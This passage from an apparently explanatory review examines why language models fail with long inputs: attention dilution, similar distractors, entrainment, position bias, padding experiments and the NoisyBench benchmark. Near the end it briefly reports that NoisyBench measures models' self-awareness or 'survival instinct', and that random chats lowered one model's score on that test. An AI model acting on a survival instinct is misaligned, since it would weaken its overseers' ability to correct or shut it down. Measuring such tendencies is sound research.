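The worked examples used one evidence token, but the same reasoning applies to a whole passage. Let G be the number of evidence tokens, D the number of distracting tokens and p the proportion of those that are hard. Write m_f for the margin of filler and m_h for that of hard distractors. Leaving out the question and instructions,

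share = 1 / (1 + (D/G) × ((1 − p) × e^(−m_f) + p × e^(−m_h)))

Length affects the evidence's share of attention only through D/G, the ratio of distracting tokens to evidence tokens. A 125-token passage in a 128,000-token context has about 1,000 distracting tokens for each of its own, so the shares in the earlier table apply almost exactly. *The First Drop of Ink* omits G from its printed formula. For this passage, with filler at a margin of 8 and no hard distractors, the printed formula gives the evidence a share of 0.02 instead of about 0.75. With G included, the curve still falls steeply at first and then flattens.

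But it does weaken the paper's further claim that in long contexts that shape depends only on the gap between the two margins. The claim holds only if filler already outweighs the evidence before any hard distractors are added, and at the measured margins it mostly doesn't.

Average margins are also only a rough guide, because softmax gives high scores disproportionate weight. Two tokens with margins of 0 and 4 add 1.02 to the sum, while two tokens with margins of 2 add only 0.27, though the average margin is 2 in both cases. A passage with one high-scoring sentence can therefore take more attention than its average margin suggests.

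The accuracy figures provide a rough check on the formula. With margins of 8 and 2, it predicts that making 1 percent of the distracting text hard causes about half of the eventual loss of attention to the evidence, and that making 10 percent hard causes 92 percent of it. Llama-3.1-8B showed only 6 percent of its eventual loss in accuracy at 1 percent hard text, and 58 percent at 10 percent. Its accuracy fell faster at first than it would if each distractor did equal harm, but much more slowly than the evidence's estimated share of attention.

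### Attempts to sharpen attention

One way to widen small margins is to divide every score by a number below 1, called the temperature, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens. When Gao and colleagues tried a temperature of 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B without retraining it, accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest that the model had learned its scores at a temperature of 1, so the change disrupted its other calculations.

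The possible gain was also small. A temperature of 0.9 raises margins of 2 and 8 to about 2.2 and 8.9, which increases the evidence's share of attention from 0.067 to only 0.084 in the example with 100 hard distractor tokens. Sharpening would also affect any heads that work by spreading their attention widely. The failure shows that this repair does not work, but it is weak evidence against the explanation.

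Changing the rule during training is more promising in principle. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proposes a temperature that adapts to how widely a head's attention is spread. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in million-token inputs to diluted attention. It considers multiplying every score by s × log N, where s is an adjustable constant and N measures the size of the input. If N is the number of distracting tokens and the logarithm is natural, a token with an original margin of m adds N^(−ms) to the sum, and N such tokens add N^(1 − ms). This total shrinks as the input grows if m × s is greater than 1, and grows if it is less.

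That condition is easier to meet for filler than for hard distractors. With s set to 0.2, filler at a margin of 8 gives a product of 1.6, so its total shrinks as the context grows. Hard distractors at a margin of 2 give a product of 0.4, so their total still increases. A larger s would make both totals shrink, but it would also magnify the advantage of any distractor that scored above the evidence.

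Some alternatives to softmax can set weights to exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies one called α-entmax, whose setting α controls how readily this happens. With α at 1.5 and a single evidence token, any token that scores at least 2 below the evidence gets no weight. In both worked examples, the evidence would receive all the attention at any context length. But if a distractor outscored the evidence by 2 or more, the evidence would get no weight.

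### The highest-scoring distractor

The examples so far gave every distractor of one kind the same margin. In practice, scores vary, and a longer context has more tokens that might score unusually high. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, developed a theory based on the highest-scoring distractor. They assume that the evidence's score has an upper limit, that distractor scores are independent draws from one bell curve, and that the model does no better than some baseline once the evidence's share of attention drops below a threshold.

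If each distractor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring high enough to push the evidence below that threshold, the probability that none does is 90 percent with 100 distractors, 37 percent with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. The highest score among N distractors is typically around √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, or 3.0 for 100 distractors and 4.8 for 100,000. The evidence's lead must grow at least that fast. This requirement is weaker than the one for dilution because it ignores the combined weight of all but the top distractor.

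The researchers checked the theory in two small open models. In Llama-3-8B, the highest attention measurements among 20, 50 and 100 distractor sentences were 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 standard deviations above a typical one, close to the predicted 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04. Gemma-3-4B matched the predictions at 20 and 100 sentences but reached 4.18 at 50, and its measurements did not follow a bell curve. The theory also assumes that distractors' scores are independent, which may not be true of sentences from the same template, since whatever makes one score highly would tend to raise the others.

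In the most striking experiment, Gemma-3-4B had to report a secret code given in one sentence among 50 distractor sentences. Some of the distractors were decoys that repeated the sentence with a different number. Each result comes from 15 trials. The last column shows the expected score from picking at random among the correct sentence and the decoys.

| Decoys among 50 distractors | Correct answers (percent) | Random choice (percent) |
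|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 67 | 50 |
| 2 | 33 | 33 |
| 3 | 40 | 25 |
| 5 | 7 | 17 |
| 10 | 13 | 9 |
| 50 | 0 | 2 |

A single decoy cut accuracy by a third, and the curve resembles the one in *The First Drop of Ink*. But if two sentences differ only in the number, a careful reader can't tell which code is correct either. Such a decoy isn't irrelevant text, because it leaves the question without one correct answer. The results are close to random choice, which is about the best a model could do if forced to name one code.

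In this easy task, Gemma answered correctly every time when the distractors gave a number with a different label, such as "backup code", so that a careful reader could rule them out. This held even with 100 distractors. Gemma also made no errors as the researchers raised the number of plain filler sentences from 100 to 400, or about 5,400 tokens.

In a separate experiment, each question contained enough detail to identify the right record. Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records, totalling about 20,000 tokens, and asked for facts such as the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records covered unrelated objects. When every record used the same sentence template for a different character, Claude answered 32 of 36 questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 58 of 60.

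GPT-4.1 made two errors, and both times it found and cited the correct record but gave the wrong answer. Claude's result is less certain, because about a third of its calls failed for technical reasons and those may have been harder cases. Both models did slightly better when the other characters shared Stannis's surname, but the difference was only a few answers.

### Words that gain from being repeated

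Distractors can also affect the answer when the model chooses its next token. At that stage it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax again, this time to produce probabilities. *Llama See, Llama Do* showed that tokens already in the context gain probability at this point whether or not they are relevant, and named the effect contextual entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses it as

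entrainment of token w = log P(w, given the context and question) − log P(w, given the question alone)

A positive value means the context has made the token more likely. The effect appeared in GPT-2 XL and all four Llama models in the original study. Even one random word was enough to cause it. For example, placing "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh made "Promotion" more likely as the answer. Such tokens usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added context could make them 10 to 100 times more likely.

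A word whose probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 will still rarely appear in an answer. Entrainment is a greater risk when the repeated word was already plausible, as "30" is in a question about notice periods. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

The researchers then looked for the heads responsible and found a set of 36 in Llama-3.1-8B that affected questions about capital cities. In one test, the context claimed that Germany's capital was Moscow and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. Setting the output of those heads to zero moved Berlin from second to 53rd among the possible next tokens, and Moscow from fourth to 68th. Performance on other tasks usually changed little.

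This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's internal calculation and observed the result. But the correct capital already ranked first across the test questions, even with the distracting context, so the change mostly widened an existing lead. For questions about the colour of fruit flesh, the correct colour had a much smaller lead with distracting context, averaging 0.97 in score, which makes it about 2.6 times as likely as the distractor. Switching off a different set of heads increased that lead to 11.16.

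Each kind of question had its own set of 30 to 110 attention heads, with some overlap between sets. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) notes that if the mechanisms are that specialised, a repair might need a separate search for every kind of fact.

Larger models were less prone to entrainment by false statements but more prone to entrainment by random words. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in seven Cerebras-GPT models ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. False statements raised the distractor's score by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A random word raised its own score by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. The Pythia family of models showed the same opposing trends.

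Even in the 13-billion-parameter model, a false statement had a slightly larger effect than a random word. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned, and that a random word contains no claim to reject. They did not look inside the models to test this. The models were all small by current standards, and all were base models, without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the trend may not continue.

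### What attention leaves unexplained

Competition for attention explains why distractors do more harm when they resemble the evidence, why the first ones often do the most harm, and why filler can matter in very long inputs. Gao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models answered correctly more often when retrieval heads gave the evidence more weight. But their own measurements are averages over many questions, so they do not show whether the models' wrong answers came on the questions with small margins. Ghaffari and colleagues leave connecting margins to errors for future work.

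If the evidence gets only a small share of one head's attention, that may not matter much, because another head may give it most of its weight, and later layers can combine what the heads pass on. The content of the competing tokens also matters, so two contexts in which the evidence gets the same share can lead to different answers. If the evidence gets 23 percent of a head's attention and thousands of filler tokens divide the other 77 percent, the filler tokens' contributions may largely cancel out, leaving the evidence as the clearest signal. But if a single old clause gets 27 percent, all of that weight supports the wrong number.

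Writing out intermediate steps does not necessarily overcome distractors. According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), those steps can't substantially help the relevant evidence compete for attention unless one of them first gives it a meaningful share.

Competition from similar text and entrainment don't easily explain why made-up words changed some of GPT-5.5's answers. The words did not resemble the questions, so the margins should have been large, and they were not plausible answers that could benefit from repetition. Dilution could explain some of the answers that became wrong, but not those that became right.

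## Position and length

The softmax formula weights tokens only by their scores and has no term for position, but moving a sentence within the context can still change a model's answer. Adding text can also change the answer, and many experiments vary position and length at once. Suppose the tenant pastes her 2025 lease, then the emails, then her question. Each additional email lengthens the context and pushes the lease further from the question, so either change might explain a wrong answer. To separate the two effects, researchers must move the evidence while keeping the length fixed, or add text while keeping the evidence in place.

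### The U-shaped curve

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of position. Each model received 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer, and the others were hard distractors picked by a search tool. This table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, by the position of the answer passage.

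| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores formed an uneven U shape as the answer passage moved from first to last among 20 passages. The score fell 22 points when the passage moved from first to tenth place, and recovered about 9 points when it came last. With no passages at all, the model answered 56.1 percent of the questions from memory, slightly more than when the answer was in the middle of 20 passages. The U shape was weaker in the other models. Claude-1.3 and MPT varied by less than 5 points, and LongChat mainly did better when the answer was at the start.

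The pattern remained when the researchers replaced the hard distractors with random Wikipedia passages, and when they shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. GPT-4, tested on a sample of 500 questions, scored higher but showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-Turbo and its 16,000-token version scored nearly the same whenever the text fitted in both context windows, so the larger window did not help.

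"Lost in the Middle" (Liu et al., 2023) also allows a rough comparison of position with length. When the answer passage came first, the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.9 percent with 10 passages and 73.4 percent with 30. Tripling the number of passages therefore lowered the score by 3.5 points, while moving the answer passage from first to tenth place among 20 lowered it by 21.6. The model scored 88.6 percent when given only the answer passage, so adding nine distractors lowered the score by 11.7 points even with the answer passage in the best position.

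In a second task, the models had to find a random identifier in a list of up to 300 and return the value paired with it. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly. The larger GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6 percent when the identifier was in the worst position, but the model answered every question correctly when the researchers put the request before the list as well as after it. The same change made little difference to accuracy on the Wikipedia questions.

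### Why the start and end might have an advantage

Repeating the request helps because most language models use causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If the tenant's question comes last, the model processes both leases without access to the question.

Causal masking also favours early tokens, and the advantage grows with each layer. In a context of three tokens, suppose each token attends equally to itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token supplies a third of the last token's content and half of the second token's. In the next layer, the last token therefore receives content from the first token both directly and through the second. The first token's share of the last token's content rises to 61 percent after two layers and 79 percent after three. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues,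 2025) proves that in a simplified model made only of attention layers, this share approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows, whatever the text contains.

Position encoding, the way a model represents the order of its tokens, usually has the opposite effect. One version, ALiBi, subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The more common rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates each list of numbers that an attention head compares by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the resulting score depends on how far apart the tokens are. Wu and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, both methods reduce the weight of distant tokens within a layer, ALiBi much more sharply.

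Across many layers, the two effects combine. With an ALiBi-style penalty of m per token, the influence of a token x places back after t layers is roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx)

The first factor, the number of ways to choose x items from t + x, counts the routes by which the token's content can reach the current position. The second factor is the penalty for distance. Their product is largest at a distance of about t / (e^m − 1) tokens. If m is 0.1, influence peaks about 300 tokens back after 32 layers and about 600 tokens back after 64.

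This formula has a single peak, so it does not produce a U-shaped curve. Wu and colleagues trained very small networks to find a matching item among eight, and obtained a U only with particular training data. When the answer was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured early items, and more layers strengthened the preference. When the answer was always first or last in training, networks with position encoding learned to do well at both ends and worse in the middle, while networks with causal masking but no position encoding learned to favour only the start. Ordinary training text may also concentrate important information at the start and end, since articles often open with their main point and conversations end with the latest request, but an experiment on artificial items can't establish that.

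*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections to the theory. In a real model, these connections add each layer's result to what was already at a position instead of replacing it. Tokens therefore keep more of their own content, which strengthens the influence of the most recent ones. With residual connections included, the calculated influence was often U-shaped across positions. Its average mismatch with the measured influence, across 30 combinations of model and dataset, was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for Wu and colleagues' version.

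Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the U to the models' architecture. But they took the strengths of the attention and residual paths from trained models, so the close match does not rule out an effect of the training data. They also measured how much each token affected the output, not whether the answer was right.

Experiments that retrain full-sized models suggest that training data strongly influences how position affects accuracy. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on questions whose answers depended on short segments anywhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and reports that this largely overcame the loss of accuracy in the middle. *LongCrafter* (2026) trained the same two base models on several datasets and tested them with the evidence in five different places among 20 documents. Models trained on LongCrafter's own data found the evidence almost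 every time. With some of the other datasets, accuracy fell as the evidence moved later, to about 71 percent for a version of Llama-3.1-8B and 40 percent for one of Qwen2.5-7B. The architecture may create a default bias toward certain positions, but the right training can evidently override it, at least among 20 documents.

### Position in more recent tests

Hong and colleagues tested 18 models with planted sentences at 11 positions and found no notable variation by position. The task was simple retrieval, so this result does not show that position no longer matters. In another of their tests, models had to copy a long run of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single variant, such as "apples", somewhere in it. The GPT and Claude models were most likely to put the variant in the right place when it came near the beginning.

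Where position does matter, models often do best with information near the end of the input, rather than equally well at both ends. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also describes large models as usually stronger at the end of the input than at the start, although it reports one case of the reverse. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), three models benefited most from evidence in the final tenth of a 32,000-token input, and very little from evidence at the start or in the middle.

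*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the largest recent drops in accuracy. It tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi k2.5, by placing a school arithmetic problem in the middle or at the end of a long input. When the problems were in the middle of 8,000 tokens, Kimi solved 40 percent, MiMo-v2-Flash 22 percent and a Qwen model 4 percent.

Adding a second copy of the problem, also in the middle, raised Kimi to 92 percent and MiMo to 70, but Qwen stayed at 4. When the second copy was at the end, all nine models scored within 4 points (two of the 50 problems per setting) of what they scored when the problem appeared only at the end. Position therefore explains nearly all of Qwen's failure, while Kimi recovered most of its loss through repetition alone. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested this way recovered fully with a copy at the end,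 and the other two remained 10 and 12 points short.

These researchers moved the whole task, including the question. A model may fail such a test because it doesn't recognise which part of the input to act on, even if it could find a fact in the same place. The tenant's question comes at the end, so the figures probably overstate her risk.

### Longer inputs without harder questions

Scores also tend to fall as inputs grow, but longer tasks are often harder in themselves. Summarising a 300-page contract, for example, takes more work than summarising three pages. To measure the effect of length alone, a researcher has to keep the question, the evidence and the required reasoning the same.

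Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, tested the effect of input length by making several versions of each question, with padding of different lengths and kinds in different places. Reasoning got worse in every version, though by different amounts, and at lengths far below the models' maximum input length. Performance on these questions correlated negatively with skill at predicting the next word, a traditional measure of language models.

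Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, lengthened contexts from 256 to 2,048 tokens by adding text from unrelated questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5 to 57.0 percent on SQuAD, where the answer is in one passage, and from 57.5 to 30.5 percent on HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one passage. The researchers conclude that longer contexts reduce accuracy more on questions that require several steps.

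Some of the drop may come from distractors combined with missing evidence. For each question, the researchers kept a passage of at most 256 tokens containing the answer, but for HotpotQA questions this passage may have left out another necessary fact. A model given only this passage could sometimes still guess the answer because there were few candidates. The added text introduces other names and dates, which would make guessing harder.

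### Padding with blank space

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove distraction. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put padding between them. The tasks were school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval), and adding three of 50 listed numbers. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word, to check that the models could still find them.

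With essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without padding, but its accuracy on the same problems dropped by 24.2 percent. On the addition task, about 7,000 tokens of context cut its accuracy from 96 to 37 percent, although its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, the statements x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46 were followed by 25,000 spaces and then the question. The model correctly worked out that x2 is 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer. Across the tasks, 30,000 spaces lowered Llama's and Mistral-7B's scores by at least 7 points each, and lowered Llama's score on addition by 48 points.

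Models can still attend to blank spaces, so Du and colleagues next masked the padding so that the model couldn't use it. The model then had the same usable text as in the short version, but with a gap of up to 30,000 positions before the question. This table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
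|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The distance between the evidence and the question could explain these losses. Filler taking attention away from the evidence cannot, because the masked tokens received no attention. In another experiment, the researchers put the spaces before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, but these spaces were not masked and could take attention away from the evidence.

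The paper's experiments support a narrower claim than its conclusion that length alone harms performance, because each one leaves in place either the distance between the evidence and the question or competition for attention. Putting masked padding before both the evidence and the question would remove both factors. Llama and Mistral use rotary encoding, which depends on relative distance, so such padding should make almost no difference to them. Length probably harms performance by increasing distances and adding tokens that can take attention. The masked gap is also unlike anything in ordinary training, which might explain why it lowered Llama's programming score by 50 points when blank spaces lowered it by only 19.4.

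The spaces hurt commercial models less. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o got every addition problem right. On GSM8K, it lost 7.0 points, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2. The results for Claude are hard to interpret. Two of its four rows are identical, which suggests a copying error. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so many of its replies may not have been usable answers. The researchers did not test recitation in the commercial models, so "perfect retrieval" in the title applies only to Llama and Mistral.

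*Reasoning Shift* (2026) suggests that long inputs may also affect newer models by shortening their reasoning. It tested reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking, on difficult mathematics problems with and without additional context. With the added context, the models wrote up to 74 percent fewer reasoning tokens, and scores on one set of olympiad-style problems fell by 9 to 15 percent. The shorter reasoning may have caused some of the errors, but this correlation does not prove it.

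As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant evidence, then start again with only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. It also raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 percent with no padding, so shortening the input does not account for the whole gain. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark. The method depends on the model reciting the right text. If the tenant's assistant recited the 2023 clause, it would answer from the wrong lease because the right clause would no longer be in the context.

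### When the evidence uses different words

Longer inputs reduce performance more when the evidence is less similar to the question. Hong and colleagues wrote eight alternative answer sentences for each of two questions, varying how close they were to the question in wording and meaning, and scored that similarity with five embedding models. In short inputs, the better language models found even the least similar sentences. As the inputs grew, performance fell faster on those sentences than on the more similar ones. Each sentence and its question stayed the same at every length, so the difficulty of matching them can't explain the decline by itself.

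NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, minimizes the words shared between the question and the sentence that answers it. In one example, which Hong and colleagues reprint, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Hong and colleagues report that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's question pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, so a low score can reflect missing knowledge as well as difficulty finding the sentence.

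*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives results for two small models on NoLiMa and on a RULER question-answering task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each input length, in tokens.

| Model and test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
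| Qwen3-4B, RULER | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B each lost about a tenth of their RULER score between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half and Qwen3-4B lost almost all. The researchers adjusted the rotary encoding according to the question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 56.5 percent at 4,000 tokens and 29.1 percent at 32,000. This was a large improvement, but the score still fell by about half between the two lengths.

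*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the supporting sentence as well as answer. The citations help show whether a model that answered wrongly failed to find the sentence or failed to use it. The paper's title identifies finding the sentence as the main difficulty, whereas Du and colleagues emphasise what goes wrong afterwards. Both may be right about their own tests, because Du and colleagues made the evidence as easy to find as they could, while NoLiMa makes it hard to find.

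### Long conversations and long copies

Hong and colleagues also used LongMemEval, a test in which a model answers questions about earlier conversations with a user. They compared full histories, averaging about 113,000 tokens, with shortened versions of about 300 tokens that kept only the relevant parts. They removed ambiguous or unanswerable items, leaving 306 questions. Every model did significantly better on the short versions. Turning on reasoning improved scores on both versions, but scores on the short versions remained higher.

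One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates. Claude models had the largest gap between the two versions, mostly because they abstained often.

This is closer to ordinary use than an input full of spaces, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the full histories also contain some distractors and the model has to find several remarks that the short version supplies together. Still, the result shows what the tenant might gain if a system could pick out the right 300 tokens for her.

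In the word-copying test, Hong and colleagues varied the input from 25 to 10,000 words, and every model family copied less accurately as the input grew. Some models produced too many words, some too few, and some wrote words that were not in the input. But the required output grew along with the input, so a longer test also gave the model more chances to make a mistake. The failures are striking because a conventional program could copy the text perfectly, but they are weak evidence about whether a model can find one clause in a long lease.

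### Advertised and usable length

A model's usable length, as distinct from its context window, is the longest input at which it still does a particular task well enough. It depends on the task and on the standard. If the standard is keeping at least 85 percent of the score at 4,000 tokens, the longest usable input tested for Qwen2.5-7B is 32,000 tokens on the RULER task but only 8,000 on NoLiMa. Qwen3-4B also reaches 32,000 on RULER, but on NoLiMa it already falls short at 8,000. These figures are generous, because a model that scores low at 4,000 tokens can meet the standard with an even lower score.

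OpenAI has released two long-context tests as public datasets, and they measure different abilities. In one, MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a long conversation contains several similar requests, and the model must return the response to a particular one, such as the second. The other requests are hard distractors, so the task resembles choosing between the tenant's two leases. But in MRCR the prompt identifies the request, whereas the tenant needs the model to work out which lease applies.

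GraphWalks gives the model a network of points labelled with random codes and asks it to follow the links outwards from one of them. Links the search doesn't use look just like the ones it needs, so they can act as distractors. A longer input also means a larger network, which makes the task harder, so it's impossible to tell from a falling score alone how much of the decline is due to length. Neither test measures whether a model can spot evidence worded differently from the question, as NoLiMa does.

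A product can also read less text than its underlying model can accept. Khan and Allan Kevin T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, studied Laya, a small model that chooses among fixed answers to a question about a text. The underlying model can accept 8,192 tokens, but the released English version reads only 512, including the question and the options, and drops the end of anything longer. When the evidence was in the dropped part, accuracy was 26.4 percent, about the same as guessing.

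Even with a window of 2,048 tokens, putting 100 tokens of office boilerplate before the evidence reduced Laya's accuracy from about 60 percent to 38 percent. Its confidence averaged 0.57 whether or not the evidence was within its window. The software records when it has cut a text short, but this warning also appears when the evidence was in the part that Laya read. The documents were artificial, and a small classifier may not behave like a large assistant.

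## Reasoning from evidence once it is found

A model locates the evidence when it picks out the right part of its context, and uses the evidence when it draws the correct answer from that part. The tenant's assistant would do only the first if it quoted the 60-day clause from her 2025 lease but told her that notice given on 10 March ends on 9 April instead of 9 May.

A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed, so some researchers also ask the model to recite or cite the relevant passage. Experiments by Ghaffari and colleagues and by Du and colleagues showed that a model can do this correctly and still give a wrong answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same pattern in some RAG systems, which retrieve the passages they need but fail to use them when the user spreads a question over several messages. Recitation is an imperfect check, however, because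 the instruction to repeat a passage prompts the model to look for one, and the model may overlook the same passage when answering a question.

Writing out its reasoning gives a model a chance to discard the 2023 lease, but an early error can carry into later steps. If the model writes that the notice period is 30 days, the wrong figure is then in the context twice, once in the old lease and once in the model's reasoning.

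*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested that danger by inserting unhelpful thoughts into models' reasoning. The models could accurately identify such thoughts when asked about them, but struggled to recover when the thoughts were in their own reasoning, even with an explicit cue to do so. Larger models were more easily distracted than smaller ones when the inserted thoughts were short and irrelevant. The result shows that recognising a bad step and abandoning it are different abilities, though models might recover more easily from mistakes they make themselves.

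### NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench to test reasoning models on 11 datasets. Three require answers from retrieved documents, and three contain difficult problems in mathematics, science and logic. Another three test for social bias and for signs of self-awareness or a survival instinct, and two simulate customer service with software tools.

There are 2,766 examples in each of four conditions: the question alone, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with hard distractors. The chats come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some datasets already included hard distractors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote others. The researchers used a language model to check that these neither changed the correct answer nor gave it away, and removed 2.7 percent of the examples. This is a weaker safeguard than the manual checks used for GSM-IC.

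The table shows each model's average score across the 11 datasets.

| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
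| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Hard distractors lowered every model's average score the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on questions without distractors, but gpt-oss-120b did slightly better with hard distractors. All seven models date from 2025, so newer models' scores may drop less.

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one document dataset, but only from 65.6 to 64.0 on another. These scores don't show whether it failed to find the right passage or failed to use it. Competition mathematics is more informative because the problem itself contains everything the model needs, leaving little to search for. Gemini's score there fell from 87.7 to 83.2, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 76.0 to 41.4. Much of R1's drop was therefore probably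 due to errors in reasoning.

### The 80 percent headline

The paper's introduction reports a drop of up to 80 percent in leading reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini's largest drop was 38.3 percent. The 80.6 percent drop was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

The choice of average also enlarges the headline figure. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which for 11 scores is

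harmonic mean = 11 / (1/x_1 + 1/x_2 + ... + 1/x_11)

A score near zero has a very large reciprocal, which can outweigh all the others. With hard distractors, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 on the retail customer-service task. The reciprocal of that score is 1.25, out of a total of 1.74 for all 11 scores. The losses are still serious with an ordinary average. The 8-billion-parameter model falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of about 45 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 80.2 to 57.0, a loss of 29 percent.

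A second claim is that random distractors can undermine a model's alignment, its tendency to behave as its developers intend. The text cites drops on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, but both lower scores come from the condition with hard distractors. Gemini scored 90.0 on BBQ with random documents and 84.0 with random chats. The survival-instinct test supports the claim better, because random chats lowered Gemini's score from 84.4 to 53.7 and hard distractors barely changed it.

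The datasets also count success differently, which affects how to read the scores. On most, a model gets credit if at least one of several attempts is right (eight attempts, unless the dataset had its own rule), so a person who asks only once should expect worse results. The customer-service tasks require every attempt to succeed.

### Agents and longer reasoning

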